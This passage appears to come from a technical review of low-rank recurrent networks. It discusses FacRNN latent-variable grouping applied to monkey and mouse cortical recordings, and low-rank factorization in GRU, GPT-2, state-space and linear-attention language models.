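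Li and colleagues tested whether two groups would correspond to horizontal and vertical hand movement in recordings of 154 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex. With one latent variable per group, the match had an R² of about 0.65, compared with about 0.5 for networks without groups. With two variables per group, it rose to about 0.8. The monkey reached in eight evenly spaced directions, so the task did not favor horizontal and vertical axes. Yet the match was best for those axes and became much worse when the researchers rotated them by 45 degrees. Without groups, no axes gave a consistently better match.

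Statistical independence is still different from the absence of coupling. Take two latent variables with

dκ₁/dt = −κ₁ − ωκ₂ + noise

dκ₂/dt = −κ₂ + ωκ₁ + noise,

where the noise is independent and equally strong in both. At any given moment the two variables are statistically independent, whatever the value of ω, although each may strongly drive the other. A penalty that compares the variables only at the same moment cannot detect this interaction. For linear networks, Li and colleagues also describe a version that restricts the couplings directly by setting the entries of the overlap matrix between groups to zero.

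External inputs create another difficulty. Li and colleagues fitted FacRNN to images of a mouse's cortex during rapid air puffs to its whiskers. With the latent variables split into six groups of two, activity locked to the puffs was concentrated in one group, whereas without grouping it was spread over many variables. But the model, like JEDI, received no external input, so the connections it inferred between brain regions could partly reflect a stimulus that reached several regions at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge both this omission and the need to choose the number and size of the groups in advance. They tested the method on simulations and recordings, and it is not yet known whether it can divide up a network trained on a demanding task.

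### Low-rank language models

Low-rank matrices are also common in language modeling, but mainly to reduce the number of parameters. Miceli Barone trained GRUs to predict the next character of English text. A network with 6,985 units, rank-64 matrices and added diagonals had 2.54 million parameters and a perplexity of 2.76, meaning that it was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.76 equally likely characters. A full-rank GRU with 3,298 units needed 33 million parameters for a perplexity of 2.77. Because every unit has separate gates and diagonal connections, the low-rank network does not reduce to 64 latent variables. Similarly, the low-rank weight change in the LSTM that classified film reviews reduced the storage the network needed but did not give equations for its computation.

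Kamalakara, Locatelli and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Low Rank Training of Deep Neural Networks*, factorized the weights of GPT-2, a transformer language model. Training with factorized weights from the start gave worse results than ordinary training, but the model improved considerably when 40,000 steps of ordinary training came first. The effective rank, defined here as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one, averaged about 206 across layers. Even a much lower rank would not have produced a flow field, because a transformer processes its input through a series of layers with different weights. The latent reduction requires the same output and selection vectors to act repeatedly on the state while the leak removes everything outside their span.

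Recurrent language models update a state repeatedly, but that is not enough for the theory of low-rank recurrent networks to apply. Many state-space models, a family of recurrent language models, use diagonal recurrent matrices, so each component of the state keeps its own time constant, as in the rate network with different diagonal entries. Linear-attention models add an outer product to a memory matrix for each word or word fragment. The rank of that matrix describes what the model has stored so far, whereas the theory concerns the rank of fixed connections. To obtain a flow field for either kind of model, one would have to find a few variables whose future depends only on their present values and the incoming text.
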